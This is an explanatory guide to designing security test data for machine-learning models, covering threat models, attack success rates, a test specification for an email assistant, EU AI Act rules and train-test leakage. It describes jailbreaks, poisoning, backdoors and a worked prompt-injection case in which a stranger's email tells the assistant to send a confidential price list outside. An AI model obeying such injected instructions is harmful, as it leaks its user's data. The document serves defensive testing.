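# Test data for assessing the security of machine-learning models

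## What a security test of a model asks of its data

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers collect data, choose a kind of model, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's many numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. A spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, and it learns from messages that people have already sorted. A large language model learns to continue text by training on a huge body of it, and further training teaches it to answer questions and refuse some requests. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Software carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats.

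Developers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to choose what training does not determine, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training. They use the test set for neither, so its examples are new to the finished model. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also defines these roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation to "confirm the expected performance" of a system before it goes on the market.

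An ordinary test set measures a model's expected performance. Its examples are a sample, and the share that the model gets wrong estimates what Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call the generalisation error, the error to expect over all valid data. The estimate is good if later inputs come from the same source as the sample, but Zhang and colleagues warn that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. An attacker violates this assumption much more thoroughly by picking inputs *because* the model fails on them. Collecting more ordinary data does not help, since a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same average error.

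Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) distinguish correctness from robustness in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*. Correctness is how well a model behaves on unseen inputs from the same distribution as its training data. Robustness is how little its behaviour changes when someone or something slightly disturbs the input. The two do not always increase together, so a tester may need a different test set for each.

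### Average error and worst-case error

Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad an output is; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If *D* is the distribution that ordinary data come from, the average error is the expected loss over *D*:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

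Now let an attacker change each input before the model sees it. Call *S(x)* the perturbation set of *x*, meaning all the versions of *x* that the attacker is able and allowed to produce. For an image it might contain every picture that differs from the original by less than some fixed amount per pixel. For an email it might contain every rewording that keeps the message's point. The worst-case error is

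$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \ell(f(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

The outer expectation is unchanged because the attacker still starts from ordinary inputs, called seed inputs in testing. The maximum inside it is new. Since the attacker may leave *x* unchanged, the worst-case error is never smaller than the average error.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A spam filter receives 500 spam messages and catches 480 of them, or 96%. A spammer can reword each message in 200 ways without spoiling the sales pitch. For 360 of the 480 caught messages, exactly one of the 200 rewordings gets past the filter; for the other 120, none does. Assume that the filter also misses every rewording of the 20 messages it missed originally.

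| Wording of each message | Spam caught, of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 480 | 96% |
| One rewording, at random | about 478 | about 95.6% |
| The worst of the 200 rewordings | 120 | 24% |

If a tester tries one random rewording per message, the filter catches on average 360/200 = 1.8 fewer messages, and the tester will probably conclude that rewording hardly matters. A spammer who starts from the same seed inputs and tries all 200 rewordings of each against the same filter gets most of the mail delivered.

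A tester could try all 200 rewordings in the example, but real perturbation sets are usually far too large to test in full. A random sample gives a fair estimate of an average but can easily miss a maximum, so testers instead search for inputs that the model handles badly and report the worst result they find. Apart from sampling noise and mistakes in judging the results, the measured worst-case error is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and it can be far too low if the search was not thorough.

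Testing matters more for machine learning than for, say, cryptography. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as NIST AI 100-2e2025, says that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography. Most defences are adopted because they seem to work in tests. The taxonomy equates accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance, and it reports a trade-off in which systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack.

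### Security, robustness and safety

A model can also fail when nobody is attacking it. For example, a diagnostic model that did well last year may start to make mistakes after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Testers use "edge case" for a rare or extreme input that can occur without an attacker, and "adversarial input" for one that someone made or chose to cause a failure.

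*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. Robustness means reliability under bad conditions, whatever their cause. A model can be reliable at something harmful, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that the Act uses "robustness" for resilience against accidental errors and faults (Article 15(4)) and puts deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity" (Article 15(5)). Recital 76 likewise ties cybersecurity to "malicious third parties". What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore counts mostly as cybersecurity under the Act, and a developer who reads only the robustness clause could miss the requirements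 that apply to it.

Rare inputs matter more in test data for security than in test data for accidental failures. An operator may decide to accept a model that fails by accident on one input in a million, but an attacker who can find that input can send it every time, however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

### Threat models and the main kinds of attack

The maximum in the formula is undefined until we specify what *S(x)* contains. More generally, a security test needs a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows, and can change or query. If the spammer could have made only 50 rewordings, the same filter would probably have scored better than 24%.

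In the NIST taxonomy an attacker may want to

- break availability, so that other people cannot use the system properly;
- violate integrity, so that the system produces what the attacker wants;
- compromise privacy, by learning restricted facts about the training data, the model or the information it can reach;
- enable misuse, which applies to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) and means getting round the limits that the owner has put on their outputs.

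An attacker's capabilities range from sending queries and reading the answers to altering inputs, training data, source code or the model's parameters. With generative systems, an attacker may also control resources that the model will read, such as a web page. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but testers also run white-box attacks because they come closest to the worst case.

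In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, as spammers do to get past a filter. Researchers have used evasion to make classifiers label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples or tampers with the model's parameters. The aim may be to degrade the whole model, to change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. An ordinary test set is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, because its examples are unlikely to contain the trigger and the model can pass them all.

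*Privacy attacks* need not make the model give wrong answers. The attacker studies the model's outputs to reconstruct training records, to find out whether a given person's record was in the training set, or to infer something about the training population as a whole. In *model extraction*, the attacker targets the model itself, using its replies to queries to work out its architecture or parameters, or to build a working imitation. NIST classifies this as a privacy attack. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a good copy can take their time preparing white-box attacks on it.

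Generative models can also be attacked through language. In a jailbreak, which is the typical case of misuse, a user gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user or operator. NIST also counts what users type themselves as prompt injection, and calls the hidden kind "indirect". Hidden instructions can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. They are more dangerous when the model is an agent, because they can get it to run code or send private files to a stranger.

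The taxonomy leaves out ordinary break-ins, such as an attack on the server where the model runs. These belong to conventional cybersecurity, but a full assessment of a deployed system has to cover them too.

### Test cases, an oracle and an adequacy criterion

The tester still has to turn the threat model into a test. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report (TR 104 066) from the European telecommunications standards body, divides a security test into three components. Test cases are the inputs that the tester feeds to the model to expose a vulnerability. A test oracle determines whether each case passed or failed. The tester uses an adequacy criterion to measure progress and decide when to stop. All three components come from ordinary software testing, and each is harder to provide for a learned model.

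Someone testing an ordinary program can read its code and write test cases that exercise each branch. A model's behaviour depends on parameters learned from data, which is why ETSI wants security testing to extend to the training data too. Failures are also harder to count. As Ghamizi and colleagues explain, a failing input usually has many close neighbours that fail because of the same defect, so ten thousand failures may come from a single weakness. A system that goes on learning in use can also answer the same input differently next month.

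The oracle is harder because there may be no recorded right answer. Zhang and colleagues quote Davis and Weyuker's remark that nobody would need to write a program to find an answer if the correct answer were already known. For slightly altered inputs, testers generally reuse the seed input's label, which works only if the alteration preserves the meaning. If a rewording turns a sales pitch into a harmless note, a spam filter is right to let it through, and the test should not score this as a failure. A language model's reply has no label to reuse, so a person or a program must judge whether it gave the attacker what the attacker wanted.

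As for adequacy, ordinary testers often measure how much of the code their tests have run. Researchers have built analogues that count which parts of a neural network a test set activates, but ETSI warns against relying on these alone. It prefers to measure robustness directly, against a target that the tester sets in advance. One such measure asks for the distance δ around an input *x* within which the model's answer stays the same:

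$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \delta$$

where the double bars are a standard measure of distance between two inputs. Extending the guarantee from one input to all of them can be infeasible for large networks, as ETSI concedes. In practice, then, many tests stop when a budget of inputs and attempts runs out, and their results mean little to a reader who does not know the budget.

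The 2024 report covers single machine-learning components but not their integration into larger systems, so it is only a starting point for agents. ETSI (2026) has since released EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life cycle.

### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a security test is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal within a stated number of attempts. In the spam example, the attacked cases are the 480 messages that the filter had caught. The rate is 360/480, or 75%, if the attacker tries all 200 rewordings of each message, but the expected rate is under 0.4% if the attacker tries only one at random.

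Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name itself misleads. It suggests the fraction of *attacks* that succeed, whereas the figure normally gives the fraction of *goals* that the attacker achieves, and a goal may get one attempt or hundreds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

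$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, that comes to 98%.

The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival. But their method drew 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single reply. The two percentages therefore measure different things and don't show which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent undisguised harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the model set to vary its replies widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. These models are old and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but for any model that samples its replies, drawing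 more of them raises the chance that at least one will count as a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, including access and resources. The number of attempts also affects the rate when the tester combines individual results into one verdict per goal. If two tests differ on any of these points, a gap between their rates may result only from that difference, in which case a buyer can't use it to judge which model is harder to attack.

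## From threat model to test-data specification

Attack success rates from different tests are comparable only if the testers made the same choices, so testers should settle those choices in writing before they collect any data. This document, the test-data specification, records which inputs the test needs, who may see them, how to score the results and when the data go out of date.

A usable specification has about eleven fields. The list is a working convention, so a tester could merge or split some of them. If a field is left blank, its value tends to be set by accident. For example, if nobody decides how many attempts the attacker gets, the number will depend on how much computing time is left.

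### The fields

The specification starts with the *asset and attacker goal*. The asset is what the owner wants to protect, such as a mailbox or the records a model learned from. The goal should be an event that a tester can check in a log, such as a confidential document reaching an outside address. "The attacker misuses the assistant" is too vague to test. Each goal needs its own entry and success rate, since an assistant that never leaks a document may still be easy to trick into sending spam.

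*Attacker knowledge and access* determines who has to write the attacks. If the attacker can read the model's parameters, a ready-made list is not enough, and the tester needs attacks computed from those parameters. An outsider who can only send messages is easier to imitate. This field should also record what feedback the attacker gets. An outsider with an account on the same product can practise on it, and one who sees which messages get a reply learns something from every attempt.

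The *Allowed changes* entry should define the perturbation set *S(x)* exactly enough for a second person to decide whether the attacker could have made a given test case. For an image, the entry might be a maximum distance from the original, and for an email, a list of the parts that a stranger controls. An entry that is too narrow makes the system look safer than it is, and one that is too wide leads developers to work on failures that no real attacker could cause.

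For the *seed inputs*, Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, recommends writing a few dozen examples per category by hand and then using software to generate more. The examples should resemble what the product will receive in use and vary in length, vocabulary, topic and phrasing. This advice is for hand-written queries that already aim at a policy violation, but most of it also applies to harmless seeds.

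*Attack families* group the attacks by method so that the tester can report a success rate for each, because a single average can hide one method that works nearly every time. The entry should specify whether each family consists of a static attack set or of adaptive attacks against this system. It should also list the known families that the test leaves out, since the results provide no evidence about them.

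*Benign controls* are included because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. For some inputs, it is hard to say whether the system should help or refuse. Scale AI's DualChem consists of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 models that Scale tested often differed from experts on how serious a question was, and mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as dual-use. For such questions, the specification has to record who decided the right response.

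The *oracle* field names the rule, program or person that decides each case, and the evidence used. An agent's own report that it sent nothing is poor evidence if the tester could have checked the outgoing mail. The *number of attempts* field states how many tries the attacker gets per goal, whether the attacker sees each result before trying again, and what score the system needs to pass. How many attempts to allow is a statistical question, but the number has to be recorded before the first run.

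The remaining fields concern the data's upkeep. *Provenance* records who or what made each item, when, and from which seed. It also covers labels. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), the English edition of an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, requires developers to document how they made the labels and how they check them, for example by having two people look at each one.

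*Access rules* determine who may read the test data, and in particular whether the model's developers may. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes one of the stricter arrangements, in which model providers submit their models to a closed environment run by NIST and get back scores on data they never see. Few companies can build such an environment, but even a small one can keep some of its test cases from the people who tune the system.

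The *expiry date* is when the tester stops relying on the data. It can come early if an item leaks or attackers find a method the data doesn't cover. A test result can expire sooner than the data, because it applies only to the version of the system tested. After an update, the tester may be able to run the same data again to get a new result.

### Which data each attack class needs

The threat model also determines the form of the data. Depending on the attack, the tester needs altered inputs, altered training sets, or records whose history they know.

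| Attack class | Data the test needs |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Labelled seed inputs that the model gets right, and altered versions for which the label still holds |
| Poisoning that degrades the whole model | A clean training set, copies with a stated share of bad examples, and an ordinary test set for comparing the resulting models |
| Poisoning aimed at chosen inputs | Clean and tampered training sets, the chosen inputs, and similar inputs whose answers should not change |
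| Backdoor | Inputs with the trigger, the same inputs without it, and inputs with harmless features that resemble it |
| Reconstruction of training records | Records known to be in the training set, and comparable records that the model never saw |
| Membership inference (was this record in the training set?) | Records known to be in the training set and records known not to be, similar in source and date |
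| Property inference (what is true of the training population?) | Several models, trained on data with and without the property |
| Model extraction | Queries within the attacker's budget, and separate inputs on which to compare the copy with the original |
| Jailbreak | Requests that the model should refuse, disguised versions of each, and harmless requests that look similar |
| Prompt injection | User tasks, the outside material that each task makes the model read, and versions of that material with hostile and with harmless instructions |
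| Availability attack | Inputs that are unusually slow or costly to process, and ordinary inputs as a baseline |

An outside assessor can't run every test in the table. The poisoning and property-inference tests require training models, and membership inference requires a reliable record of the training set's contents, which often only the developer has. A company that buys access to a finished model can usually test evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection, but it depends largely on what the supplier is willing to show about poisoning and backdoors.

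### A worked example: an email assistant

Suppose a firm wants to give its staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can search a user's mailbox, read messages and attachments, and send mail in the user's name. Strangers can write to the user, so the model will read some text from people the firm hasn't vetted. The firm is mainly worried about prompt injection, and its assessor fills in the specification as follows. The numbers are invented.

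| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset and attacker goal | Goal A: confidential text from the mailbox reaches an address the attacker controls. Goal B: the assistant sends a message that the user did not ask for. |
| Attacker knowledge and access | An outsider who knows the product and has an account to practise on. The attacker can't see the user's mailbox or the assistant's standing instructions, but does see any mail that arrives at the attacker's own address. |
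| Allowed changes | Up to two emails per attempt, each with a subject, a body and one text attachment, 2,000 words in all. No forged sender inside the firm, and no control over the user's request. |
| Seed inputs | Four invented mailboxes of about 200 messages each, with ten user tasks per mailbox, such as summarising, searching and replying. Each mailbox contains five secrets that occur nowhere else. |
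| Attack families | Five: open instructions in the body; instructions presented as office procedure; instructions that a human reader would not see; instructions split between two emails; instructions in an attachment. Images and web links are left out, because the assistant can't open them. |
| Benign controls | The 40 tasks with no attack, and 80 cases in which an email contains a legitimate request or merely discusses AI assistants. |
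| Oracle | A program searches all outgoing mail for the secrets. A person reads every sent message that the task did not call for. Unsent drafts do not count as successes, but the assessor reports them. |
| Number of attempts | Ten runs per case. In addition, testers write adaptive attacks for 20 combinations of task and goal, with up to 100 attempts each. To pass: no leak at all, unrequested mail in at most 3 of the 150 sealed cases for goal B, and correct completion of at least 95% of control runs. |
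| Provenance | Staff and a named text generator wrote the mailboxes; no real mail. Each attack carries its author, date, family and seed, and a note if someone had already published it. |
| Access rules | Developers may see one mailbox and its cases. The assessor keeps the other three sealed. |
| Expiry date | Six months after first use, or at once if a sealed item leaks. A new model, tool or defence calls for a new test. |

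The 40 tasks, two goals and five families make 400 attacked cases, each run ten times, for a total of 4,000 runs. The adaptive phase adds up to 2,000 attempts, and the 120 controls add 1,200 runs. Of the attacked cases, 100 use the open mailbox and the other 300 are sealed, with 150 for each goal. A case counts as a success for the attacker if any of its ten runs succeeds. The assessor also reports the share of individual runs that succeed.

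To run a case, a program loads the sales department's mailbox into a sandbox, a copy of the mail system that can't reach real people. One of the five secrets is a code number in a price list. The program adds the attacker's email, which contains an instruction to send the price list to an outside address, and then submits the user's request that the assistant summarize the week's supplier mail. Afterwards the program searches the outgoing mail for the code number to check whether the assistant followed the attacker's instruction.

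In one of the control cases, the firm's outside accountant emails to ask for the same price list, and the user tells the assistant to deal with her request. Sending the list is correct in this case. The accountant's email and the attacker's could be almost identical, apart from the sender and the address. The label "attack" must therefore apply to the combination of the email, its sender and what the user asked for, so a data set that stored only the messages would be unusable for this test.

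Some of the other entries were judgement calls. The assessor puts the attack straight into the mailbox, although the firm's spam filter might have stopped it. This makes the test harsher, but the result doesn't depend on a filter that someone else may change. The search for secrets can miss a leak, because an assistant could paraphrase a price list without mentioning the code number, so a person also reads the unexpected messages.

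The entries can also go out of date together. If the firm lets the assistant open web links, the allowed changes expand to include a stranger's web page, which none of the 400 cases covers. If the firm makes users approve each message before it goes out, the present oracle becomes too crude, because the assessor would need to find out how often users approve a message they should have stopped. Measuring that requires human test subjects as well as test data.

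### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products. An ordinary office email assistant would probably not qualify, but one that ranked job applications probably would. The two articles were due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

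Article 10 requires testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. A set of attacks is deliberately unrepresentative, but the same paragraph allows a provider to meet the requirement through a combination of data sets. The sensible reading is that a provider keeps an ordinary test set for representativeness and adds an attack set. Article 10 does not specify what the attack set should contain.

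Article 15(5) lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and requires measures against them where appropriate. An assessor can use this list as a minimum set of attack families and check whether the provider tested each one. The Act does not specify how strong the attacks should be or what failure rate is acceptable. It only requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Providers choose their own thresholds, but Article 9 requires them to define these and their metrics before testing, which an auditor can verify from the dates on the documents.

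Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It is much easier to check that a provider did and documented the testing than to judge whether the testing was good enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps a little with that judgement. Under Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter, evaluations must show internal validity (the result comes from what is being tested, not from a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. The email assistant's specification would help with all three, but the appendix does not specify how many test cases would be enough.

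Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows that standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The candidate for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It was still a draft in early 2026, so following it did not create this presumption.

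### Standards and guidance

Europe has a finished standard for AI security, ETSI's EN 304 223. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally, according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). It has the same thirteen principles as the earlier technical specification, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

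ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the 2025 text, developers *shall* have every model they release tested as part of a security assessment, operators *shall* test before deployment, and both *shall* protect test data against unauthorised access. They *should* use independent security testers. Developers *should* also treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which supports the expiry rule in the email example. An auditor can check all of this by asking for records. But the text doesn't specify what a security test should contain, how many cases it needs or what score is good enough, so a company could satisfy the testing provisions with a weak test.

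The standard refers assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on checking conformity. ETSI has also published a report on test methods, TR 103 910. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the report contains metrics for robustness and security. It can help an assessor choose a method, but as a technical report, it imposes no duties.

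The Fraunhofer catalogue goes furthest in specifying the data themselves, although the German original dates from 2021 and its examples mostly concern classifiers. One item, "Data for testing robustness", is close to a partial specification. The developer has to justify the choice of data sets and show that the disturbances in them resemble an attack or technical fault that matters for the application. A developer who made the test data by altering other data or by running attacks must justify both the method and the underlying data. The developer also has to document how they assessed the integrity of the sources.

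The same item covers developers who use one method to make both robust training data and test data. Suppose they train an image classifier on pictures rotated by 90 degrees and test it on other pictures rotated by 90 degrees. The classifier may pass because it has learned that particular rotation, and still fail on pictures rotated by 45 degrees. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore require a discussion of whether the test disturbances vary enough to reveal such overfitting. Developers of language models make the same mistake, though it is harder to see, when they train an assistant to ignore five known styles of injected instruction and then test it on new messages in the same five styles.

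The catalogue also requires a target range for each type of disturbance, and documentation of any target the system misses. This gives an assessor a definite target to test against. But the developer sets the range and only has to explain why it is suitable, so an assessor who doesn't know the field well could accept a lenient target with a plausible explanation.

In the United States, the closest equivalent is voluntary and covers a different kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing and running automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores, and reporting the results. It focuses on what models can do. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers quote its statement that many of the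 practices also apply to properties such as robustness, and they urge NIST to widen the scope. The draft was apparently still not final in July 2026, when an international guide that builds on it linked to the January version.

Parts of AI 800-2 fit a security test with little change. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a post on a French-language security blog, the draft recommends canary strings, unique sequences of characters that help evaluators check whether a model saw the test questions during training. DCOD also reports an example budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for an agent's input and output. In the specification, the canary would go under provenance and the budget under number of attempts. A security test also needs a separate budget for the attacker, because this one covers only the agent under test.

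The international guide is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as the network's first guide on best practice. The guide excludes red-team testing (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses), even where evaluators could automate it. It also excludes tests of agents and advice on building one's own evaluations. Testing the email assistant requires all of these, so the guide is useful mainly for its general practices of defining precisely what a test measures, listing what the test excludes, and checking automated scoring against human judgement on a sample.

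NIST has since moved towards tests that organisations design themselves. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method by which an organisation builds an assessment from its own objectives. It is meant to suit many kinds of AI system, including agents. In November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

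ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, is the international standard most likely to cover attack testing directly. Part 2, an overview, was published as a technical specification in 2025, when Part 7, on red teaming, was still in preparation. The ETSI provisions, the Fraunhofer item and the AI Act do not specify a number of attack cases or a pass mark. Assessors have to derive both from their own threat model, and a buyer who wants to know what "tested" meant should ask to see them.

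## How security test data differs from training data, and how to keep them apart

The assessor of the email assistant keeps three of its four mailboxes sealed. This protects the result only if the developers haven't already trained the assistant on something very similar, which is hard to ensure. Security test data also needs different handling from training data, because some practices that improve training data spoil test data.

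### The two kinds of data compared

| | Training data | Security test data |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach the model its task | Find inputs with which an attacker succeeds |
| Distribution | Usually close to what the model will meet in use | Deliberately unrepresentative: mostly attacks, plus harmless cases that resemble them |
| Labels | The right answer for each input | The attacker's goal, what counts as reaching it, and which responses are acceptable |
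| Size | As much as the developers can collect and afford to use | Often hundreds or thousands of cases, each of which may need many runs |
| Provenance | Often recorded only for whole sources | Recorded for each item: author, date, seed and attack family |
| Secrecy | Can matter for privacy or business reasons, but publication does not stop the data from working | Essential for the final test, because developers can tune a model to attacks they have seen |
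| Useful life | Until the task or the world changes | Until the items leak or attackers move on |

Cleaning methods that suit training data don't always suit security test data. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, a guide to managing machine-learning projects, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) recommend that a team write down what plausible data look like, such as the expected range of each value, and then exclude anything that doesn't fit or check it by hand. Applying the same filter to a set of attacks would probably remove some of the best ones, because attackers often use implausible inputs. The guide's advice to keep every version of the data does apply to security testing, because a tester may later have to prove that a particular attack did not exist when the developers trained the model.

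Wrong labels also do more harm in a test set than in a training set. A few hundred mistakes in a million training examples usually matter little. But the email assistant passes only if it sends unrequested mail in at most 3 of 150 sealed cases, so four wrong labels could fail an assistant that should pass.

Old attacks are still somewhat useful for testing, partly because an attack made for one model often works on another. ETSI's 2024 report says a database of adversarial inputs is worth building for this reason. A tester learns much more when an old attack works than when it fails, because a failure may mean only that the developers fixed that particular attack.

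### Why a representative test set is still needed

Suppose a firm buys a filter that catches 90% of prompt injection attacks in incoming email and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. On a test set of 400 attacks and 120 harmless emails, it flags 360 attacks and two or three harmless emails, so about 99% of its warnings are correct. Now suppose that one real email in a thousand is an attack. Among 100,000 emails, the filter catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 1,998 harmless messages, so only about 4% of its warnings are correct and staff would soon ignore them.

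The attack set gave a fair estimate of the share of attacks caught, but the firm can't use it to judge how useful the warnings will be, because that depends on how common attacks are. To estimate how common they are, the firm needs a sample of its ordinary mail. It can also use the sample to check whether the 2% figure holds for its own mail, which may be quite different from the tester's 120 harmless emails.

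*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the US Department of Defense, recommends that evaluators report performance under both average and worst-case changes to the inputs. It recommends the worst-case test even where an attack is unlikely, because the test may reveal weaknesses that an average hides.

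A representative test set isn't enough by itself to assess security. ETSI's technical report TR 104 221 (2025) describes an attacker who modifies the learning algorithm so that the model gets certain inputs wrong but still does well on the client's test set. The training and test sets also usually come from the same collection of data. If someone has poisoned that collection, both sets may contain poisoned examples, and the test may count a planted wrong answer as correct.

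### Duplicates and variants of one seed

The simplest way for separation to fail is for the same item to appear in both the training data and the test data. A tester can find exact copies by computing a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files. A single extra space changes the hash, so the tester should first remove differences in spacing, capitals and character encoding, though hashing will still miss items that differ in any other way.

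To find near duplicates, the tester can count the word sequences that two texts share, or use a model to compare their meanings, and then read the most similar pairs. Any similarity threshold will produce errors. A low one flags unrelated emails that share the usual courtesies, and a high one misses paraphrases. In security data, a good benign control is also supposed to be almost identical to an attack, so a program that deleted near duplicates would probably have deleted the accountant's request for the price list. It is safer to keep both the control and the attack and put them on the same side of the split.

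Many near duplicates come from the tester's own methods. Suppose a tester writes 100 seed inputs, makes ten variants of each, and randomly assigns 800 of the 1,000 variants to training and 200 to testing. For each test item, the training set then contains on average about seven of the nine other variants of the same seed, and the chance that it contains none is below one in a million. The model can do well on this test by memorizing the seeds.

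Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, warns of the same mistake in ordinary machine learning, where developers enlarge small datasets with altered copies of the data. Splitting the seeds before making the variants prevents this. An auditor can check the split by looking up each item's seed in the provenance record, provided the record is accurate.

Splitting by seed can still fail, because an attack case often has more than one origin. Suppose the email assistant's assessor had written ten hostile messages, one for each combination of goal and attack family, and pasted them into all four mailboxes. The developers would already have seen the attacks in the sealed mailboxes, even though the mailboxes themselves were new to them. The sealed cases need different messages, ideally written by a different author. A text generator counts as an author, since two people who give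 it similar instructions may get much the same attacks.

Information can also leak when the training and test sets share no items. Lones gives the example of developers who use the whole data set to choose a model's features, and only then set the test data aside. A security team makes a similar mistake if it adjusts a filter's threshold until the filter stops the test attacks. Comparing hashes won't detect this kind of leak, so the auditor has to ask how the team made its choices and in what order.

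### Malware and the split by time

Splitting data at random is a mistake when the data change over time, and researchers have studied this mistake especially closely in malware detection. By 2018, published papers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detecting malicious Android apps. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags), and a perfect detector scores 1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that the way researchers chose and split their data commonly inflated such results.

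Many of the papers used cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the data randomly into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. When the apps come from several years, the detector trains on some that are newer than those it is tested on, an advantage no detector has in real use.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They tested Drebin, a fairly simple linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

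| How the researchers chose the data | F1, Drebin | F1, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Most of the drop from the first row to the last comes from how malware evolves. Malware occurs in families of closely related programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of each family into the training set, which makes the others easy to recognise. In real use, the detector must also classify programs from families that did not exist when the developers trained it.

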